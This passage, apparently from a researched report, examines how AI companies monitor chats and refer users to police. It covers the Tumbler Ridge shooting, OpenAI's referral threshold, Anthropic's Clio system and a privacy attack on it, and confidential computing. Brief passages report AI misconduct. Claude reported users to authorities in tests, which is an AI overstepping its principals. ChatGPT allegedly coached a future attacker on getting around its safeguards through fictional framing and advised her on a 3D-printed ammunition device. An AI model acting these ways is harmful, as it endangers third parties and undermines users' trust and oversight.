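Even careful users may have been surprised by all this. A clause about preventing misuse could refer to an automatic filter, and few people reading it would picture an employee deciding whether to call the police. A company can satisfy its lawyers with such a clause and still leave most customers with a false idea of the service. Users were shocked in August partly because OpenAI had told them so little in its earlier wording.

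### What the companies did next

In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, published in *Fortune* five days after the Claude launch, Goldman (2025) praised Anthropic's openness but asked, "will the inevitable backlash discourage other AI companies from being just as open?" She thought this was likely, and noted that rivals were already publishing less. In March, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card, a shorter document similar to a system card. In April, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

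Both examples predate the Claude controversy, so companies had other reasons to publish late or not at all. Goldman's argument is still plausible. Anthropic took most of the blame for a behaviour common to its competitors' models because it had looked for the behaviour and published the result. The technology publisher O'Reilly carried a similar comment that commended Anthropic and said most other developers would no doubt prefer to keep quiet. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, called the system card a "treasure trove" but agreed that the model should not behave that way.

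Anthropic kept publishing safety tests after the controversy. It left the system card online and is known to have withdrawn only Bowman's post. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* describes, and Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models covered whistleblowing. In October, Anthropic released more tests, along with the software behind them so that others could run their own. A year after the controversy, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 still covered a wide range of tests. Bowman also co-wrote the 2026 research on misbehaving agents.

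This is good evidence about Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety and so would have more to lose if it stopped publishing such results. It is weaker evidence about other developers, because if one of them ran the same kind of test and decided not to publish, nobody outside the company would know.

The Claude controversy was about reports the model itself made in tests, not Anthropic's own misuse monitoring. Critics of OpenAI did object to its monitoring, but the company kept it. On 2 September, a week after its post, OpenAI promised new protections for teenagers and people in distress by the end of the year. It was still not referring self-harm to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). There is no sign that the criticism led OpenAI to review fewer threats or make fewer referrals.

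OpenAI did change how it described its monitoring. In its October 2025 report on malicious use, the company said that it looked for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions" and tried not to disrupt ordinary users' work. Finding such patterns still requires examining many conversations, though the wording may suggest that the company reads less. The statement was also about scammers and state-backed hackers, not the threats that had caused the argument in August.

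By 2026, OpenAI was publishing a much fuller account of the whole process. It was also under pressure to report more people because of the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The backlash of August 2025 seems to have led to somewhat better explanations, but not to less monitoring.

### Do people hold back when they think someone is watching?

Monitoring that makes people afraid to ask lawful questions does harm even when reviewers make no mistakes. The best-known evidence for this chilling effect comes from Wikipedia. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), legal scholar Jonathon Penney used the Snowden revelations of June 2013 as a natural experiment.

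Penney chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, based on keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He collected their monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014. He estimated the trend before the revelations in June 2013 and tested whether the level or direction changed afterwards, a method called interrupted time series analysis. Views dropped immediately by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure. They had been rising before the revelations and declined for the rest of the period. Penney also looked at articles on less sensitive subjects and did not find the same pattern.

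The study counted page views rather than people, so it can't show who stayed away or why. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 probably sent many people to articles about bombs shortly before the revelations, and some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. The public view counts of the time also left out Wikipedia's mobile site, just as readers were moving to phones. That shift was gradual, so it could explain some of the long decline but not a sudden drop. Comparing the sensitive articles with others helps account for the move to phones, but less for the effect of the news. The immediate drop is therefore fairly convincing evidence that some readers were frightened off, but the lasting decline is much weaker evidence.

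Nobody has published a similar study of ChatGPT around August 2025. Wikipedia publishes the number of views for each article, but only OpenAI knows what its users ask about and whether they changed their habits after the news.

Two small studies from 2026 look at what chatbot users say about themselves. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Participants worried that a chatbot might flag what they wrote or that a court might order the company to hand it over. Most accepted these risks because the answers were useful, and many had shared intimate details. Abortion was the main exception, and people in the states that ban it were more worried.

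Chatbot companies monitor chats in much the same way in Texas as in California, so that difference between states suggests the participants were more afraid of the law than of a company employee reading their chats. The evidence is weak because each group had only nine people. Kaleva and colleagues also interviewed no one who avoids chatbots altogether, so they missed the people most affected.

For *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, including 60 who were LGBTQ+ and some who avoid chatbots. They asked about 15 situations involving health or relationships. LGBTQ+ participants were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used a chatbot in a given situation. The comparison group had only 13 people, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 19 points. Some participants hid their identity from chatbots. One man said he would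 be scared that a chatbot was "somehow hooked up to the government trying to track transgender people", though he himself called the idea "conspiracy stuff".

But others said they confided in a chatbot because it felt more private than talking to a person, especially if they had not yet told anyone about their sexuality or gender. Participants also gave many reasons for avoiding chatbots that were unrelated to privacy, including flattery, wrong answers and a preference for human company, so a fear of monitoring can't explain the whole gap.

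Penney's result applies only partly to AI companies. The NSA is a government agency that collected data in secret, while OpenAI mostly bans accounts and reports a small number of users. A person who reads about car bombs has more to fear from the NSA than from OpenAI. But police referrals give the government some of what a company finds, and people in both 2026 studies worried about what a government might learn from a company. The chilling effect is probably strongest where the state is hostile to something that is legal or recently was, and weak for most everyday questions.

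OpenAI's exception for self-harm follows similar reasoning. Someone who expects a police visit may not tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, and then it can't direct them to help. One participant in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues said a chatbot had suggested many ways to seek help when they were suicidal. No study has measured how many people would stay silent if the exception ended, but a company considering that change would have good reason to find out first.

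## What changed after OpenAI banned a future mass shooter without telling the police?

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user's account, and it decided not to report her to the police. In August, people complained that the company might report them to the police. On 10 February 2026, the banned user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia, Canada. Bereaved families and politicians asked why OpenAI had not told the police, and the company said that it would have done so under its newer rules.

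### The ban and the attack

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse monitoring flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press article *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that she had described gun violence scenarios over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took the messages as a sign of real danger and urged managers to contact the Canadian police.

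The managers decided not to tell the police. OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company says it found no credible or imminent planning. It also told the *Journal* that calling the police unnecessarily can distress people and invade their privacy. Many users evidently shared that concern in August, but their anger cannot have influenced a decision made in June.

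She kept using ChatGPT after the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI has said it found only after the police had named her. Missing that account was a separate failure from the decision not to call the police. If OpenAI had found it sooner, its staff could have reassessed the danger using her more recent messages.

On the day of the attack, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students aged 12 and 13 and a 39-year-old educational assistant before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

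After the attack, OpenAI employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that also polices the town. The public learned from the *Journal* on 20 February about the banned account.

Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June would have saved anyone. The RCMP had already dealt with the attacker over her mental health, and officers had once taken guns from the family home and later returned them to their lawful owner. The police would therefore have had good reason to take a report from OpenAI seriously. But they already knew about a troubled teenager in a home that had contained guns, and knowing this had not been enough to prevent the attack.

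### How OpenAI changed its threshold

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, where they met him and other ministers on 24 February. He said afterwards that he was disappointed that they had brought no substantial new safety measures. Two days later, OpenAI said that it had changed its rules and that under the new ones it would have sent the attacker's messages to the police. It also promised further steps to satisfy the government, according to *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

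OpenAI's basic test for telling the police has barely changed. In February, OpenAI described it as an imminent and credible risk of "serious physical harm" to others. In its April account of its safety work, OpenAI left out "serious physical" but kept "imminent and credible". The evidence that staff need has changed more, since a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time.

The word "imminent" fits this case badly, because the attack came eight months after the ban and the company had found no imminent planning in the messages. If OpenAI would now report the same account, it must be interpreting "imminent" loosely, and users can't tell from the published wording how loosely. OpenAI could also change its threshold for reporting considerably without changing that wording.

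OpenAI's statement that its new rules would have caught this attacker is also weak reassurance, because it is easy to write a rule that catches a case you already know about. To judge the rules, outsiders would need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. OpenAI could at least roughly estimate this number from its records, but it has not published an estimate.

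Older research on school shootings supports dropping the requirement for an explicit plan. In 2002, the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks between 1974 and 2000. In 81% of them, at least one other person knew the attacker was thinking about or planning something. Only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their targets beforehand. A company that waited for a direct threat would miss most attackers of this kind. But the study covered only people who had attacked, so it can't show how many others talk the same way and never attack.

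### The lawsuits

Families of victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California on 29 April (Urquhart, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*). Staff and former students of the school filed 30 more in early September, bringing the total to 37 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI for leaving mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). Later that month, the province also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities.

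The plaintiffs allege negligence, so they will have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to people its user might attack, and that breaking this duty contributed to the deaths. In a California precedent, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist in that case had told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Two months later the patient killed a student, Tatiana Tarasoff.

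The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because ChatGPT's users are strangers to the company. But the plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI did assess this user. Its software flagged her, its staff discussed whether she was dangerous, and the company banned her based on its conclusion. That makes their case stronger than one against a company that never monitored its users, which gives companies an incentive to monitor less.

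*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits. The company also argues that the cases belong in Canada, because the victims, police officers, mental health providers and school officials are there, beyond the reach of a Californian subpoena. That is a fair point about the evidence, since a court can't decide what a call to the police would have achieved without hearing from the police. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company wrote that the suits would "overlap with Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices". OpenAI would benefit financially from a move, too, because British Columbia's wrongful death law does not compensate families for grief, so the award for a child's death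 is usually small.

The lawsuits also concern what ChatGPT wrote. *Mother Jones*, an American magazine, reported in September that the chatbot had told the attacker how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. In November, citing unnamed sources, the magazine reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. If the reports are accurate, both OpenAI's model and its referral process failed, and a lower threshold for referrals would not have fixed the model.

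On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the shooter's ChatGPT logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She wrote that a central issue was "ChatGPT's responses to an individual who identified herself as a minor" struggling with her mental health. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation as reasons to keep the logs secret, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked the court to seal them, and nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in them.

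The US Stored Communications Act bars certain companies from volunteering the content of people's communications to the police, except in cases such as emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI argued that the law covered the attacker's chats, but Corley ruled that the company hadn't shown this. Her decision was only about sealing documents. If other courts agree with her, AI companies would be free of one of the few legal limits on how low they can set their threshold for referring users to the police.

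### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI published its first figure for referrals over violence in a post entitled *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. It reported more than 200 from July to September and wrote that "these referrals are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As Rijo pointed out, the post doesn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a specific victim, or how many led to an arrest or charge.

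OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer arrested in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police accused him of spending two months using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

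The intervention in Brazil may have saved a life or been a serious mistake. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies might show that he was writing a story with ChatGPT, or that the chatbot had encouraged him. A company that hands over only the user's messages also leaves out any evidence against its own product.

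The timing is another problem with using this case as evidence. If the man had spent 54 days in custody by 13 August, the police arrested him around 20 June, before the start of the quarter OpenAI was reporting on, so his case was not one of the 200. It shows that a referral can lead to an arrest, but not how often that happens.

OpenAI has promised more detail in its Community Safety Reports, the first of which is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the reports will explain how it detects and investigates threats, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". The company will choose which data are relevant, and it has not promised to publish the number of referrals by country or the share that turned out to be mistaken.

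The number of people OpenAI decided not to report would be just as useful. Tumbler Ridge became a scandal because OpenAI had banned the shooter without referring her to the police, and it must have banned many other users without referring them. If the company published how many accounts it bans for violence each quarter, readers could at least see what fraction it refers. OpenAI would need help from the police to learn how many of the users it didn't refer later hurt someone.

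### What a lower threshold costs

Real plots are extremely rare among ChatGPT's conversations, so even very accurate monitoring flags mostly innocent people. This complicates the policy that seems obvious after a shooting, which is to report anyone who might be dangerous. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

If 100 out of one billion conversations reveal a real plot, software that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the rest would produce 90 true flags and about 100,000 false ones. Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be right.

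Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Strict reviewers might report 90% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones to the police. If managers tell reviewers to report more of the doubtful cases, those rates might rise to 95% and 0.5%.

| Illustrative result | Strict reviewers | Looser reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters referred | 81 | about 86 |
| Innocent people referred | 100 | 500 |
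| Plotters missed | 19 | about 14 |
| Share of referrals that are right | 45% | 15% |

The looser rule finds four or five more plotters and sends the police to 400 more innocent people, or roughly 90 for each extra plotter. Many people would accept that to stop a school shooting, but a referral doesn't always stop an attack. If the police could prevent only one in ten of the plots they heard about, they would be sent to about 900 innocent people for each attack prevented.

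The result depends heavily on how rare plots are, which nobody knows. With ten plots in a billion conversations instead of 100, strict reviewers would refer about eight plotters and the same 100 innocent people. The looser rule would refer another 400 innocent people but, on average, fewer than 0.5 more plotters.

Of the 19 plotters missed under the strict rule, ten never reach a reviewer because the software fails to flag them. A lower referral threshold can't catch those ten, but better software can. Halving the software's false flags would also halve the number of innocent people referred to the police under either rule, without missing any more plotters.

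The example's simplifications favour monitoring in some ways but not in others. It treats each conversation separately, but someone planning an attack may return to the subject for weeks, as the Brazilian farmer allegedly did, which gives the software more chances to notice. A crime novelist may do the same. The example also divides people into plotters and innocents, when the hardest cases are people who are seriously considering violence but have not decided. A police visit might help such a person or make matters worse, depending on the officer's skill.

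OpenAI's real referrals are much rarer than those in the example. In mid-2025 the company said ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or about 230 billion a quarter. At that rate, 200 referrals a quarter would be about one per billion prompts. This suggests OpenAI still uses a strict threshold, though it doesn't show that the threshold is the right one.

Reviewers' time is limited too. Reading the 100,000 false flags in the example would take more than 8,000 hours at five minutes each. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing content it has to read. If OpenAI lowers its threshold without hiring more people, reviewers will have less time for each case and will probably make more mistakes of both kinds.

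A company can act on weaker evidence when the consequences are milder. In the October post, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might temporarily pause the account if this kept happening. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) lists the other changes. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will be more cautious when recent chats contain warning signs. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

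An interrupted chat harms an innocent person much less than a police visit does, and no stranger has to read the conversation first. The new limits will annoy some historians and students. Users can also easily get around them by opening another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or switching to a different chatbot. Someone who is planning an attack may just become more careful after a chat is ended.

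### Who should set the threshold

At present, OpenAI mostly sets its own rules for when to report users to the police. It says that psychologists, police experts and civil-liberties experts advise it, though it doesn't name the civil-liberties experts or say what they recommended. In October, it described AI companies as having a role "alongside" the police, families, mental health professionals and policymakers. A company can see the conversations and knows how often its software is wrong. But lawsuits and headlines now push it towards reporting too much, since a murder victim's family can sue OpenAI for not calling the police, while someone who gets an unnecessary police visit will rarely have a case worth bringing.

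The families and the province want a court to decide whether OpenAI's judgement was good enough. A verdict could compensate them and force the company to explain itself in public, which it has shown little wish to do. But a trial has a serious weakness as a way to set the threshold for reporting users to the police, because the jury would look closely at one user who became a killer and not at the hundreds of innocent people OpenAI would have reported under a looser rule.

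Civil-liberties advocates usually want the police to have specific grounds and a judge's approval before they read private conversations. When a company searches its users' chats and refers one to the police, it bypasses both requirements. American courts generally allow this if the company searches voluntarily, because the constitutional limits on searches apply to the government. If a law ordered companies to search everyone's chats for threats, a defendant could argue that the company was acting for the state without a warrant, and might get the evidence thrown out. Lawmakers who want more convictions therefore have a practical reason to be careful about requiring monitoring.

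The police have mixed interests. Officers want to hear about a planned school shooting, and the RCMP could have compared a report in June 2025 with what it already knew about the family. But officers also have to investigate the reports they receive. The German prosecutors who described years of delay in analysing digital evidence were already struggling with reports of child abuse material, most of which include an image. A report that someone has been writing about violence gives an officer less to work with, and a force that receives too many of these reports may miss a real threat.

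A legislature could require companies to report certain threats they find, without ordering them to search. No Canadian law required this of OpenAI when it banned the attacker. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to tell the authorities if they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a much lower bar than an imminent and credible risk. It is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

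After the *Tarasoff* decision, California's legislature limited therapists' liability to cases in which a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's present criteria are broader, since staff can refer a user who has named no target. The company may therefore now report people whom a California therapist would have no legal duty to warn anyone about.

There is some evidence that a reporting duty can backfire. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted different rules for therapists after *Tarasoff*, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may hide violent thoughts if they expect to be reported, and therapists may avoid patients who have them. The estimate seems high, because few killers are in therapy, and other differences between the states could explain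 part of it. Still, the mechanism is plausible and would apply to ChatGPT too. Users who know that their violent messages can be reported to the police may send them to a chatbot that nobody monitors instead.

Unlike OpenAI's present system, a law would let the public read the threshold for reporting users and argue about it before the next attack. It could also require the police to tell companies what came of each report. Neither OpenAI nor the police can work out how many of those 200 people were dangerous without combining OpenAI's referrals with what the police found.

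## Can an AI company detect misuse without reading its users' chats?

OpenAI's staff could debate whether to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker only because they could read what she had typed. Many users dislike that access, and AI companies have been looking for ways to detect misuse with less of it. A company can analyse huge numbers of chats at once and show its staff only the patterns. It can run the model on servers whose contents its own engineers cannot see, or leave the records with the customer and receive only an alert. Software still processes every chat, because the model could not answer otherwise. But these designs change whether staff can see the text and how much anyone can find out after something goes wrong.

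### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study what people do with Claude without having staff read the conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model extracts a few facts from each chat, such as the language and the task the user wanted done, and is instructed to leave out private details. Another program turns each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the chats into groups. It places a set number of centre points among the embeddings, assigns each chat to the nearest one, and moves the points until the groups stop changing.

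Clio discards any group with too few chats or too few different accounts. For each remaining group, a model looks at a sample and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. Another model then removes any group whose summary still contains something private. Anthropic's definition of "private" includes details that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Staff can then browse a map of the groups, from broad ones such as writing assistance to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy. Analysing 100,000 chats this way cost about $49.

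Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's sorting on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Invented chats are probably tidier than real ones, and the test did not measure whether Clio could find abuse. To test privacy, they ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. But each summary covers many chats, so they checked far fewer than 5,000 summaries and could have missed a rare leak.

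### How Anthropic uses Clio against abuse

Clio is good at finding misuse that looks harmless in any single chat. In one case, it found a large group of chats, from many accounts, in which users asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the chats broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also found a network of accounts that used the same complex prompt to get sexual role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude.

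Anthropic also runs Clio when it doesn't know what kinds of misuse to look for. It did so in October 2024, after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. Most of the election chats were innocent. The accounts Anthropic removed had mainly been producing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

Clio can also reduce false positives. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's classifiers with a separate model's rating of how worrying each chat was. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for résumé help and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their characters could do. The comparison also revealed some forbidden content that the classifiers often missed.

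For safety work, however, Anthropic switches off much of Clio's privacy protection. It drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can link the results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff can see these results and, if a group looks suspicious, read the flagged conversations in it. Tamkin and colleagues disclose this, but someone who had heard only that Clio was "privacy-preserving" would not expect it. When Anthropic uses Clio to catch abusers, people still read users' chats, but Clio narrows down which ones.

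Clio is also poorly suited to the cases that cause public scandals, because it finds patterns across many conversations and one person planning an attack does not form a pattern. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". It would probably not have identified the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whom OpenAI found with ordinary misuse monitoring.

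### Can Clio's summaries leak?

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They mixed invented medical chats with real ones from a public collection, then acted as an outsider who could add chats to the pool and read the published summaries. An attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history in up to 65% of the targeted chats, and the answers were almost always right. The automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

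The attack worked on fewer targets when the pool was larger, and Annamalai and colleagues accept that an attacker might have to add millions of chats to the real system. They reported the problem to Anthropic, which questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring protections. In August 2026, Anthropic described a trial in which outside researchers could run studies with the system, now renamed Anthropic Insights. It also published some of the summaries, and auditors it had hired could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider a dishonest researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who knew what a study would look for. Their criticism seems fair now that more people have access, though nobody is known to have tried such an attack on real users.

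A mathematical guarantee of privacy would be more reassuring than a series of models instructed to leave out private details. *Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to the results. The noise ensures that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor, usually written e^ε, apart from a very small allowance in some versions. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the results reveal almost nothing about whether a particular record was in the data. This is excellent protection for a study of how people use chatbots, but the system cannot identify an abuser because its results hardly depend on any one person.

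### Servers that the operator cannot look into

With confidential computing, a company runs software in an isolated area of a processor. The chip encrypts that area's memory, so the people who run the server ordinarily cannot read it, even if they fully control the rest of the machine.

Before sending anything, the user's device checks the server through remote attestation. The server's chip computes a hash of the software loaded into the sealed area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The device verifies the signature and checks the hash against a public list of approved versions. If both checks pass, the device encrypts the request so that only the sealed software can decrypt it. The model answers inside the sealed area, and the software can then delete everything.

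Attestation proves which software is running, but outsiders must be able to inspect that software to check that it is harmless. A company could put a misuse classifier in the sealed area beside the model, and inspectors could then see what the classifier could report. Users would have more reason to trust this system than a privacy policy, which staff can break without anyone noticing.

Apple has used this approach since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the AI on an iPhone. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) calls it at least a partial answer to the problem of running AI on a company's servers without giving the company broad access to the data. An iPhone will send a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple's design deletes the request after answering it, allows only predefined types of technical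 record to leave the server, and does not attach the user's identity. A classifier on the server could block a dangerous request, but Apple would not know who had sent it, and nobody could link it to a request the same person made a week earlier.

Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing, both announced in 2025, work much like Apple's system. Google's handles some Pixel phone features, and Meta's can summarise unread WhatsApp messages or suggest wording for a reply. Both pass requests through relays that hide where they came from. As with Apple's system, software inside could check each request, but investigators have no user history to examine and no way to compare accounts.

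These companies gave up that ability for services that offer fairly few ways to misuse them. It is hard to do much damage with a summary of a family's WhatsApp messages. The companies' experience is little evidence of whether a general chatbot, which people can ask about explosives or hacking, could safely go without investigators.

Confer, a chatbot from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, is a closer test. It answers general questions inside sealed servers and stores past chats encrypted with keys the company doesn't hold. A classifier could run there too, and because users have accounts, it could in principle report which account had triggered it. Staff would then have to decide whether to ban someone without seeing what the person wrote. They could see that a group of accounts had signed up or paid in a similar way, but not that their users were all asking for the same thing.

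OpenAI is working on these problems as well. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads its privacy infrastructure team, argued in a talk called *Improving Safety with Privacy* that sealed servers could support strong safeguards without routine human access. He also listed difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Someone has to look at the evidence when a user appeals a ban or the company investigates an incident. A company also has to improve its classifiers often, and outsiders have to check each new version.

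A processor's sealed areas can be breached. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from these areas in recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack required physical access to the server, which rules out most criminals, but not the company that owns the machine or a government that can give that company orders.

### Zero data retention

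For some years, businesses such as banks and hospitals have been able to ask for zero data retention. The AI company can still check each request as it arrives. Anthropic also keeps its classifiers' results under these agreements, so it can notice an account that repeatedly triggers the classifiers even though it no longer has the text.

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI decided that checking requests one at a time was not enough for their strongest models. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then ask about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could come from a security professional, but together they might be part of a cyberattack.

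Anthropic's first solution was to keep prompts and answers. Since 9 June 2026, it has by default retained them for at least 30 days on its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says staff cannot read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in cases such as an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic expected the rule to put off businesses used to having nothing stored, according to a company risk report quoted by Axios. Many businesses did decline to use Fable 5, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test and did not want to expose its secret questions.

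On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the system can find patterns across related requests while keeping the company's promise not to retain data. When a classifier refers an exchange or the system samples one, the software encrypts it and saves it in the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps only an index and a reference to the record's location, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective. If the automated checks find a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious it is. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate, and can choose to show OpenAI the text if it wants to appeal. The rollout began on 22 September.

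As Convective points out, the customer now has up to 30 days of encrypted records to protect, which most people would not call "zero retention". CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Companies therefore have to choose what to keep and who holds it.

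Besides its exception for suspected CSAM images, OpenAI can tell a particular customer that a model is no longer available with zero retention. Under one arrangement, OpenAI then keeps encrypted logs on its own systems, which its staff may read only if the law requires it. Under another, reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, it can keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest businesses but could also alert a dishonest one.

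In September, Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system designed with more than 100 businesses, including large American banks. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks a moving window of recent activity for signs such as attempts to build cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. It sends its flags directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

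The new system was not ready when Anthropic announced it. In the meantime, eligible customers can use its Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Classifiers still check every request as it comes in, but Anthropic has temporarily given up the 30-day record for these customers, which in August it called essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. It may have judged the risk small because they are established businesses using the model internally. It has also reserved the right to withdraw the arrangement.

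Leaving the investigation to the customer makes sense when the customer is the likely victim. If a thief steals a bank employee's password, or an AI agent starts doing things nobody asked for, the bank's security team will want to know and is better placed than Anthropic to understand what happened. It makes much less sense when the customer is the one misusing the model, or is a small firm with nobody to read the alerts. OpenAI can still decide from the alerts alone to cut off such a customer. But it would have little evidence to give the police, and it could not check whether its software had made a mistake unless the customer agreed to share the text.

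None of this applies to most of the people who were angry with OpenAI in August 2025. Private Safety Processing is for businesses, and OpenAI does not offer zero data retention on its free or paid consumer plans. Field reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that Anthropic began training on consumers' chats that year unless they opted out, and extended the retention period to five years for those who did not. Unlike large businesses, which can negotiate over privacy or take their money elsewhere, ordinary users have to rely on the settings a company gives them.

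### Legal privilege and encrypted ChatGPT

Legal privilege stops a court from forcing certain people, such as a lawyer and client, to reveal what they said to each other in confidence. In September 2025, Sam Altman wrote that consumers' conversations with AI about sensitive matters deserved the same level of protection, and that OpenAI was pressing policymakers for it. Under his proposal, automated systems would still monitor for serious misuse, and human reviewers might see the most critical cases, such as threats to someone's life.

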